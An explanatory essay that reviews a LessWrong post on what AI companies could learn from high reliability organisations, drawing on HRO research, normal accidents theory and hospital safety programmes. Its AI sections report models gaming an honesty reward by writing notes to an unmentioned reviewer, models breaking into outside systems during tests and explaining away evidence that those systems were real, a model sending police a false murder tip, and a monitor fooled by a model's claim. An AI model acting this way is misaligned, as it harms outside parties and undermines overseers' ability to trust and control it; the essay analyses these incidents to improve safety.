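# Raemon's "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies": what AI companies can learn from organisations that rarely fail

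## The post and the research behind it

A high reliability organisation (HRO) does complex, dangerous work with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers have studied HROs since the 1980s to find out what their staff do differently, and managers elsewhere, notably in hospitals, have tried to copy them. On 4 August 2022, a writer who goes by Raemon asked whether AI companies could learn from HROs too. The post, "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies", appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI.

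Raemon is on the team that runs LessWrong and has been an organiser there since 2011. Raemon described the post as a "quick review of some existing literature" in the reading list of a longer follow-up from March 2023, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. Much of the post summarised a single management book, *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. This account of the post relies on Raemon's later writing and on LessWrong's summary of the post, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote.

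According to the summary on LessWrong's topic page *High Reliability Organizations*, the post concluded that the research may offer AI companies useful principles, but that people in an AI company do different jobs from people on a flight deck and have different feedback loops. A feedback loop is the path from an action to evidence of whether it worked. The post also mentioned biotechnology as a field that might be worth studying. How much an AI company should borrow depends first on what the original researchers found and how they found it.

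### The Berkeley studies

HRO research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the group had become interested in catastrophes with organisational causes, such as the collapse of a walkway at a Hyatt Regency hotel in 1981 and the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. They began, though, with organisations where a disaster seemed likely but had not happened: Navy carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. (Roberts names the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case, but the group's 1987 article names the management of its power grid.) They relied on close observation because nobody yet knew enough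 about these organisations to write a useful questionnaire.

Aircraft carriers were the most puzzling case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, point out that power utilities and air traffic control depend on careful selection, long training and stable teams. A carrier's crew, by contrast, is young and largely inexperienced. Half of its officers leave every year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. These conditions would seem likely to cause accidents, yet the researchers saw very few.

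They argued that the turnover helps. Because people are always leaving, someone is always training a replacement, and nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning. Newcomers question routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing, and long-serving petty officers carry what they know from ship to ship. The formal hierarchy also matters less during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck may halt them without asking a superior, and is not punished if the decision turns out to be wrong.

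The group also found extensive cross-checking. Before an aircraft lands on a carrier and hooks a cable, the crew must set each of the four engines that control the cables to suit that aircraft's speed and weight. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are relayed, ready to react to anything that sounds wrong. By April 1987 there had been 250,000 such landings on the USS Enterprise, requiring about a million separate settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. For the fleet as a whole, experienced personnel guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

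### Normal accidents

These results mattered because they challenged a well-known theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he summed up as "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

On this theory, a system is at risk when it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or make sense of at the time. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly alters the rest, which leaves little time to step in. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a case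 from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had fitted a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. The accident showed interactive complexity because no one had intended the safety feature to interact with the cooling system, and tight coupling because part of the core melted once the coolant stopped.

The Fermi case also shows why Perrow was so pessimistic about remedies. Adding a backup or safety device creates new interactions between parts, and it may also tempt people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind where an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, accept the point about backups but think the conclusion goes too far, because Perrow considered hardly any other remedy. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with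 a harmless one, simplify a design, or separate its parts so that a problem in one does not spread to the others.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In his reading, the HRO researchers accept that human reasoning is flawed but think a well-designed organisation can make up for people's known weaknesses. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, reproduces the conditions Sagan drew from their work. Leaders put safety first. There are backup channels for communication and decisions, and people close to a danger have the authority to respond to it. The organisation recruits for a strong safety culture, trains constantly, and learns from accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

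It is hard to test these theories against each other. Perrow predicts an accident eventually, so a long run without one doesn't refute him. The HRO researchers predict fewer accidents rather than none, so a single accident doesn't refute them either. Sagan therefore looked at near misses. No US nuclear warhead has ever gone off by accident, but in formerly classified archives Sagan found a history of alarming close calls, including cases from the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1968 crash of a bomber at Thule, Greenland. This evidence leans towards Perrow but does not settle the matter, because a defender of the HRO view can answer that reliable organisations keep close calls from becoming catastrophes, as happened in each of these cases.

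Another possibility is that the two camps were describing different things. Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley cases were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. If that is right, the safety of these organisations is what Perrow would have predicted. The argument seems stronger for air traffic control than for carriers. Rochlin and colleagues themselves remarked that controllers stay well within safe limits, but they thought carrier operations were so intricate that no single person could know every task involved.

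### *Managing the Unexpected*

Weick and Sutcliffe turned this body of research into advice for managers in general. Their book came out in 2001, with revised editions in 2007 and 2015, and its cases vary by edition. The 2007 edition opens with a forest fire, and the 2015 edition has a long study of the 2008 failure of the bank Washington Mutual.

The book's central claim is that expectations get people into trouble. A plan is a set of expectations, and people who have one tend to read new information as a sign that it is working. Trouble usually begins with small discrepancies, which are easy to fix early but also easy to explain away. By the time they are obvious, they are hard to fix. So Weick and Sutcliffe want people to respond strongly to weak signals, which they admit goes against instinct.

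Their example is a forest fire. In May 2000 a crew set out to burn 300 acres of the Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico to clear fuel that could feed a larger fire. The man in charge had rated the burn as low to moderate in complexity. He had used an incorrect scoring scale posted on the internet, and none of five federal agencies had noticed the error. The correct scale would have rated the burn moderate to high, which was more than he was qualified to lead and called for more firefighters in reserve. Nobody revised the ratings on the day. Around midnight he sent most of the crew down the mountain because many of them seemed exhausted, which left six people to hold a fire that was more active than expected. At three in the morning he asked for twenty fresh firefighters, but the dispatcher told him the request had to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. Later that morning the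 dispatch office refused to release a crew until he declared that the fire had escaped, although he wanted the crew to prevent an escape. The fire escaped that afternoon, and two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it burned down 235 homes. The fire caused $1 billion in damage.

Weick and Sutcliffe divide the work of managing such events into anticipation and containment. Three of the book's five principles concern anticipation, which means noticing that something is going wrong while it is still small. The other two concern containment, which means limiting the harm from whatever gets through and recovering quickly. The fire crew failed at both, because it under-reacted to warnings and then had nobody rested enough to cope. Containment matters to Weick and Sutcliffe's argument because they do not believe that any organisation can foresee everything. They say that an HRO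 makes errors like any other organisation, but the errors do not disable it.

They are also confident that the lessons apply to other organisations. Every organisation has beliefs about its hazards and rules for avoiding them, and overlooks events that do not fit those beliefs. HROs notice such events sooner and revise their beliefs more often. On this view, an aircraft carrier differs from an ordinary company only in degree, so a reader like Raemon has good reason to try the principles on a new industry.

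The book plays down power and money. *High reliability organizations* lists several things that other writers on the subject stress but Weick and Sutcliffe do not, including a commitment to safety at the very top, where it competes with cost and profit, and a safety executive who does not report to the heads of production. The book's principles mostly concern attention. At Bandelier, part of the trouble was a dispute over whose budget would pay for the extra crew, which more attentive firefighters could not have resolved on the mountain.

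### What studies of successful organisations can prove

The Berkeley group picked its organisations because they seemed to be doing well. Roberts concedes that most HRO research still selects on the dependent variable, meaning that researchers choose their cases by the outcome they hope to explain. Even if every organisation in the sample trained its staff constantly, that would prove little until someone checked whether the organisations that had disasters did too.

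An observer also cannot easily tell which habits matter. Roberts repeats an apocryphal story about an officer inspecting an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with an arm stretched out and a fist clenched. Nobody could say why, until a veteran of the previous war explained that the soldier was holding horses that were no longer there. Anyone who used that crew as a model would have copied this useless habit too. The Berkeley researchers arrived when their organisations already worked well and knew little about how they had got that way, and Roberts thinks they probably failed to spot some obsolete habits like this.

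Researchers also disagree about how to measure success. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, it was an HRO. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any dangerous business still in operation would pass this test. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and they note that carrier landings have a rather poor rate compared with many other high-risk activities. Rochlin offered a better definition in 1993, based on the demands an organisation faces: it must stay safe to be allowed to continue, it must perform well at the same time, and it cannot rely on trial and error to learn. A researcher could choose cases by those demands before counting accidents, so the sample would include some failures.

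A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks when the accident is rare. If an operation has gone right *n* times in a row, and the attempts are independent, the record rules out (with 95 percent confidence) only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. A million cable settings without a lost aircraft put the rate below about three in a million, which is impressive, but thirty years without a meltdown at one reactor only put the yearly risk below about one in ten, which is not reassuring.

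Studying disasters as well does not fix the problem if the investigator already knows how each case ended. Ignored warnings are easy to find after a fire like the one at Bandelier, but no one has counted the burns where similar warnings were not followed by disaster. Weick and Sutcliffe also list wildland firefighting crews as HROs, with the proviso that only the better organisations of each type rarely fail. A crew that fails badly therefore drops out of the group that the theory has to explain.

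The most persuasive evidence in the early work is a comparison that the researchers came across by chance. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from the training period of one carrier they were following. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw greater risks to people and equipment. The case shows the same kind of organisation with less of the training that supposedly makes it reliable, but it covers only one ship, and the researchers judged the risk by impression.

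Raemon noticed that the list of model organisations is short, and blamed this partly on a lack of research but largely on the world not being very good at reliability. The carriers show that a young crew with constant turnover can do extremely dangerous work and rarely have serious accidents. The explanations for their success are still plausible guesses. Testing them would require introducing the practices at an organisation with a poor record and counting the accidents, which is roughly what some American hospitals set out to do from about 2007.

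## The five principles applied to an AI company

The hospitals were trying to adopt Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles. The definitions in *Managing the Unexpected* are narrower and more demanding than the principles' names, which sound like things any manager would already agree with. Some of the principles suit an AI company better than others.

### Noticing trouble early

Preoccupation with failure means treating even a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, because several small faults could one day coincide. At Bhopal, the faults included broken gauges and alarms, a missing isolation plate, and English manuals that the plant's staff could not read.

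An HRO assumes that it could fail in ways nobody has thought of yet, whereas ordinary risk assessment lists the disasters people can imagine and guards against those. HRO staff treat a close call as evidence of danger, where others might take it as proof that the safeguards worked. They also distrust long periods without incident, because success tempts people to cut safety margins.

In an AI company, staff would have to investigate odd behaviour in a model even when it did no harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February of that year. While training a model, staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. The company threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend this kind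 of strong response to a weak signal.

Companies' published policies are weaker on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion was a process for finding unknown risks before a model's release. Nine companies scored zero and none scored more than 10 percent. Most of the frameworks cover a few familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

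Reluctance to simplify means choosing deliberately what to leave out, since nobody can run an organisation without categories and summary figures. People in an HRO also become uneasy when a new event looks familiar, because the resemblance may hide an important difference.

The book's example is the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, observers saw a burst of debris at the root of its left wing. NASA classed problems as "in-family" if its engineers had seen and understood them before, and "out-of-family" if they were new. Managers called the debris strike "almost in-family", and people came to think of it as a tile problem, a matter for routine maintenance. Because of that label, further investigation seemed unnecessary. But the debris had breached the wing, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

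AI companies use labels of this kind too. If staff file a strange result under "hallucination" or "misconfiguration", they may never learn what caused it, and a good average score on a safety test can hide a few alarming answers. The principle would require companies to keep the original records, split categories that have grown too broad, and give people who disagree the time and standing to argue. Few frameworks provide for such disagreement. Stelling and colleagues looked for people with a formal role in challenging management's decisions about risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's score of 50 percent, among the three highest, was for a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on each model, though the company's leaders can still decide without the group.

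Both of these principles carry over easily. They concern how people treat evidence, and researchers can apply them at their own pace.

Sensitivity to operations is harder to transfer. It means paying attention to front-line work as it happens. On a carrier, the deck crew must watch the aircraft that is landing now and leave the wider strategy to others. Weick and Sutcliffe add that managers can only know what is happening if people are willing to tell them, so managers miss things when front-line workers are afraid or indifferent.

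When a researcher chooses training data, the effects of a bad choice may take months to appear, unlike those of a mistake in landing an aircraft. But AI companies now also run agents, which are models that act on computers for long periods without a person directing each step. In the Anthropic tests discussed below, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Running an agent is an operation in Weick and Sutcliffe's sense, and somebody has to watch it as it happens.

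In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that an organisation can keep human oversight on paper while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a system. They also expect people to trust a usually reliable system too much, because serious failures are too rare to correct that trust. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how common the problem is. Anthropic has admitted to a similar problem. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

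### Coping with what gets through

Commitment to resilience means being able to catch an error, keep it small and recover from it, even though breakdowns can still happen. By the time fresh firefighters reached the Bandelier burn, the remaining crew had been working for close to thirty hours. The normal pattern was sixteen hours on and eight off. HROs try to avoid being stretched like this by training people broadly, rehearsing worst-case scenarios, and keeping some people and equipment in reserve.

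For an AI company, resilience would mean being able to cut off a model's access within minutes, return to an earlier version, and call on staff who have time to help, and practising all of this. Of the twelve companies, NVIDIA scored highest for escalation procedures, at 75 percent, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Five scored 10 percent or less. Finding staff may be easier than it sounds. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, although it did this by pausing most new product features, not by keeping staff in reserve.

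An AI company cannot recover from every failure. It can withdraw a faulty model from its own service, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledge that in many HROs the first error may also be the last. For the worst failures, an AI company therefore has to rely more on anticipation than the book's general advice suggests.

Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The dispatcher who would not send firefighters at three in the morning until a supervisor arrived was deferring to authority. Long experience doesn't guarantee expertise, because some people repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. Even a famous expert needs checking. Paul Gleason, a legendary firefighter, took charge of the Bandelier burn the morning after it was lit. Weick and Sutcliffe think he made good decisions,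 but they raise the possibility that others watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would notice anything wrong.

Part of this principle transfers well. An engineer who sees something alarming during a training run could have the authority to stop it without asking an executive, and face no penalty for a false alarm, much like the sailor who can halt flight operations on a carrier. Pausing a training run costs money, but it is easier than halting flight operations because there are no aircraft in the air to deal with.

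Deference to expertise helps less with the decision to release a model. The principle was a remedy for decisions made too slowly or too far from the facts, but executives have weeks to decide on a release and can consult anyone they like. They are also responsible for revenue, and under most of the frameworks they have the final word. The principle does less to counter that commercial pressure. Deferring to an expert also requires that one exists. When a new model does something no earlier model has done, several people may each understand part of it without anyone understanding the whole.

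### An informed culture

All five principles depend on people passing on bad news. Weick and Sutcliffe therefore recommend an informed culture, an idea from the psychologist James Reason. It has four parts. In a reporting culture, people give honest accounts of what went wrong, including their own mistakes. In a just culture, the organisation treats them fairly by defining acceptable behaviour and not punishing failures that result from it. In a flexible culture, people can depart from the usual hierarchy when the work is urgent or varied. In a learning culture, people share what they learn from the reports so that others can act on it.

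In a just culture, someone who knowingly breaks a reasonable rule can still be punished, and may lose their job. Staff need to be able to tell in advance which actions could be punished, because otherwise the safe course is to say nothing. Managers then can't easily tell whether a month without reports means that nothing went wrong or that people have stopped admitting problems.

Anthropic's account of its own training gives examples of problems that staff at an AI company might need to report. The company found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written-out reasoning, and it traced this to several configuration errors. It tries to avoid such training because it might teach a model to conceal its real thinking. In April 2026, partly in response, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over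 10 percent of the tasks for problems. No outsider would have known about any of this, and a company only learns from such errors if the people who find them feel able to report them.

### Dietterich's version

Dietterich (2018) applied these principles to AI before Raemon did, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, taking them from a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Four have the same names as in the book. The fifth was then called "under-specification of structures", which is similar to deference to expertise but puts more emphasis on how information spreads. Reports of an anomaly go to the whole organisation instead of up a fixed chain, in the hope that someone with the right knowledge will see them.

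Dietterich, a computer scientist, was concerned more with organisations that use AI than with those that build it. The note cites the US Navy, which adopted HRO practices on ships with the automated Aegis defence system after one such ship, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Dietterich's most practical conclusion is that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work reliably.

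That would rule out some uses of face recognition. When police in South Wales used it at fifteen public events, they caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alerts were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alert and studied the pattern of errors, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed could not. By the same reasoning, an AI company's own good habits are not enough if its customers have no way to catch a model's mistakes.

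Dietterich also wanted AI systems to behave like members of an HRO. They would watch for anomalies in their own behaviour and that of the people around them, combine several different models so that one model's error did less damage, and have the power to halt operations if the human team grew complacent. AI companies now use models to monitor other models, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows some of the difficulties.

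### Near misses at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left it open. Anthropic found the incidents after a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to search about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

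More disclosures followed on 9 October. One concerned a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a model had sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in its records on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard about it on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable".

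The false tip was a near miss because it could have misdirected a murder investigation but did not. The break-ins were more than near misses for the organisations affected, although they could have done far more damage.

By the five principles, Anthropic did worst at noticing problems. It took about seven months to find the January incident. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, which falls well short of sensitivity to operations. It had also described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, but its pre-release tests did not show that anything this serious could happen. The milder behaviour looks like a weak signal that Anthropic did too little about. However, such signals are easier to pick out in hindsight, and the earlier reports also described many other behaviours that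 led to nothing comparable.

Anthropic's later investigation was better. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. That category was familiar and reassuring, rather like "almost in-family". By September, after further experiments, the company had changed its mind. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. It also said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. NASA's managers never made that kind of correction while Columbia was in orbit.

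Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. It paused some of its tests and built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect and alerts a person. It also set new rules for outside testers and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

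Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably. But another set, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. This supports Dietterich's call for varied models, but it also shows that a second model is a weak safeguard if it relies on the first model's account of events.

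Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose what to publish. But Anthropic began searching only because a competitor had reported its own incident, which is a good reason for companies to share near misses with each other as well as internally.

### Protected reporting and the OpenAI dismissals

Whether employees will report problems depends partly on what their company has promised them. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on its "speak-up culture", which covers channels for raising concerns and protection from retaliation. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75. OpenAI scored 25 and NVIDIA 10. Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and Naver all scored zero. (The paper's text counts eight companies at 10 percent or below, but its table of scores has seven.)

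Anthropic earned its score with a policy that lets staff report breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation, and lets them go to the board if the complaint concerns the executive in charge of the policy. The score is for the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework. Because the scores measure only written commitments, they don't show whether a company with a 90 follows them or whether a company with a zero protects its staff well under an internal policy.

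OpenAI's framework includes a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

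The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

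A just culture would allow a company to dismiss someone for knowingly breaking a clear confidentiality rule, but not for doing an assigned job in a way that managers later came to dislike. OpenAI's account fits the first case and Korbak's fits the second. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved. Either way, the dismissal could discourage reporting, because if the remaining staff do not know what was forbidden, the cautious choice is to tell investigators less. OpenAI could reduce that risk without publishing the details of the case by telling its staff exactly what they may share with an outside investigator and whom to ask when unsure.

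## Whether adopting the principles makes hospitals safer

Hospitals that adopted the five principles provide the best available test of them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, reviewed the results in 2019 as it was starting its own programme. Its Evidence Synthesis Program's *Evidence Brief* traces hospitals' interest in the principles to a report from 2000, in which an Institute of Medicine committee said that medical errors killed more Americans than road accidents. The committee wanted hospitals to look for faults in their systems instead of blaming individuals, and some hospitals turned to HRO research for a method.

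### The Genesis record

Raemon's example was Genesis Health System, a group of five hospitals in Iowa. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) describes its programme, which had seven elements. Senior leaders made rounds to find out what needed improving, and oversight teams looked for patterns in past errors. Staff met for five to ten minutes at the start of a shift to discuss what might go wrong. Safety coaches monitored errors and near misses. Genesis publicised "good catches", errors that someone stopped in time, and trained everyone from ward staff to board members. It also had a "red rule", which in hospitals usually means a rule that nobody may break for any reason, but the Evidence Synthesis Program found no description of the one at Genesis.

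In most of this research, a serious safety event is an error in which care falls short of the accepted standard and seriously harms a patient. Genesis recorded 8.1 such events per 100,000 patient days in 2009, 9.6 in 2011 and none in 2017. Reports of good catches and similar successes more than doubled between 2014 and 2017. Cropper and colleagues wrote that the parallel trends "highly suggest" that the programme worked, but acknowledged they could not prove it.

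The decline could have other explanations. Genesis had no comparison group, so new electronic records or better treatments could have produced some of it. The rate was also rising just before it fell, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one whatever managers do. A committee at Genesis judged which events counted as serious, and with a target of zero it might slowly have become more lenient about borderline cases. There is no evidence that this happened, but four of the paper's five authors worked for Genesis, and an outside check would have made the figures more convincing. Raemon was also unsure whether to believe them.

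### Does it take eight years?

Raemon still took the Genesis chart as a warning, because even on an optimistic reading the improvement took eight years of comprehensive change in management and culture. Raemon knew people who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) sooner than that, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 50%. Raemon therefore urged companies that planned to build such systems carefully but did not yet have a highly reliable culture to start changing in 2023.

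One case cannot establish the minimum time needed, and other hospitals reported large improvements sooner. The Evidence Synthesis Program found four programmes, including the one at Genesis, that covered a whole organisation and tracked serious safety events.

| Hospitals | Serious safety events per 10,000 patient days | Fall | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 1.15 to 0.19 | 83% | 2 years |
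| Ohio Children's Hospital Association (eight hospitals) | 0.9 to about 0.4 | 55% | 2 years |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 0.9 to 0.3 | 67% | 4 years |
| Genesis Health System | 0.81 to 0 | 100% | 8 years |

Genesis may have improved faster than the eight years imply. Its rate was 0.96 per 10,000 for 2011 and just under 0.3 for July 2013. A single month is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the fall came in the first two years. Genesis took eight years to reach zero, which is a much harder target than halving the rate.

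The Evidence Synthesis Program thought that longer programmes had larger effects. That is hard to see in the four results, because Nationwide's rate fell further in two years than Cincinnati's did in four. The results are probably not independent, since Nationwide and Cincinnati are both in Ohio and were probably among the association's eight hospitals. All four programmes used the same consultancy, and none had a control group. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

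The faster hospitals may also have had advantages, as many of the studies described hospitals that were already performing well. Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 in 2007 to 33 in 2012, and the budget grew from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Some of that growth came before the two years in which its serious events fell.

It is also unclear how much of this was cultural change, the part that worried Raemon. Serious events at Cincinnati fell by two thirds, even though staff surveys found no improvement in whether people could admit errors without punishment, and openness of communication got worse. New checklists and better investigations may have caused much of the fall, in which case the short timescales are little evidence of how quickly a culture can change. Raemon could be right that culture takes most of a decade to change, but the Genesis chart does not establish it.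 The advice to start early doesn't depend on the eight-year figure, because even a two-year programme is too slow for a company that waits until its systems are dangerous.

### Larger groups of hospitals

*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies published between 2016 and 2025. The largest before-and-after result came from a 2017 study by Lyren and colleagues of a national network of children's hospitals. Serious safety events fell by 32 percent over three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Only 21 of the study's 32 hospitals took part in the culture work meant to reduce these events.

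A result from 21 hospitals is less likely than one from Genesis to reflect a local coincidence. But these hospitals had volunteered, and Lyren and colleagues compared them only with their own earlier records. The network was also introducing "care bundles", sets of clinical practices for preventing particular harms such as infections from catheters. If infections fell, the bundles could be the cause. The Evidence Synthesis Program left the study out of its review because the intervention did not meet its criteria.

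There is also some evidence that part of the improvement would have happened anyway. Lyren and colleagues found significant falls in eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions. When researchers later analysed 99 hospitals in the same network and allowed for existing trends, they found improvement in only three of eight conditions.

In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) asked hospitals in the network to rate their own progress towards becoming HROs, and checked whether those with higher ratings had less harm. They measured harm by the total number of cases of eight hospital-acquired conditions over a year, rather than by serious safety events. The analysis included 25 of the 95 hospitals invited.

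The overall rating was not significantly linked to harm, but the part that measured safety culture was. Each extra point on that part was associated with 37 percent lower odds of being in a higher quarter of the group for harm. This gives some support to Weick and Sutcliffe's emphasis on an informed culture. However, Randall and colleagues tested four scores, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. It is also unclear whether a better safety culture reduced harm, because staff may rate their hospital more highly when fewer patients are being harmed.

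The overall result does not show that the principles fail either, because twenty-five hospitals were too few to tell a large benefit from none. The best estimate was 9 percent lower odds per point. Over about 6.5 points, a typical gap between hospitals, that works out at roughly 46 percent lower odds, but the margin of error runs from 80 percent lower to 37 percent higher.

### Better reporting can look like more harm

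Most of these studies depend on staff to report what went wrong, and the principles encourage staff to report more. A hospital that adopts them can therefore record more incidents even as it gets safer.

Recorded harm can rise while actual harm falls, because the share of cases that staff report can change. Suppose that errors harm 100 patients in a year and staff report 40 of the cases. The hospital then adopts the principles. The next year errors harm only 80 patients, but staff now trust their managers enough to report 70 percent of the cases, so the hospital records 56, which is 40 percent more than before. If staff instead come to believe that managers want no harm reported, they may report only 20 cases out of 100, and recorded harm will halve although errors harm as many patients as before.

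Something like the first pattern may have occurred at Nationwide. Its count of preventable harm rose between 2009 and 2010 before falling, and recorded drug errors and pressure sores also rose at first. The hospital reported a 35.5 percent fall in preventable harm, but measured it from the 2010 peak, so the figure may overstate the improvement. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments*, a 2026 review, calls the effect a "reporting paradox" and warns that hospitals could abandon a working programme because the early figures look bad.

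Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found almost no correlation (−0.01) between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They advised against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. Hospitals had more reports where staff said that managers encouraged reporting (0.26) and fewer where staff said that people involved in incidents were punished (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but their direction is consistent with the idea of a just culture.

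Serious events are harder to overlook than minor ones, so changes in reporting habits should affect their counts less, and counts of deaths least of all. At Nationwide, the death rate fell from 1.0 percent of patients in the eight years before the programme to 0.75 percent in the four years after it began, while the rate expected from the patients' conditions did not change. A change in reporting habits could not have produced this fall, but without a control group it does not prove that the programme saved lives.

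### The veterans' hospitals

The VA's own programme provides better comparisons. It began with a pilot at the Truman hospital in Missouri from 2016 to 2018, which Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues (2022) describe in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care*. Leaders walked the wards every day, and staff received training in teamwork, investigating errors and just culture.

Reports of events that did little or no harm rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, and the hospital's safety culture scores overtook the VA average. The rate of serious safety events did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues mistakenly say in their discussion that it fell, but their own table and the summary by Sculli and colleagues both list no change. The rate of near misses fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients. Staff were reporting more events in general, so this fall probably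 wasn't just a failure to report near misses, although staff may have started to classify some events differently.

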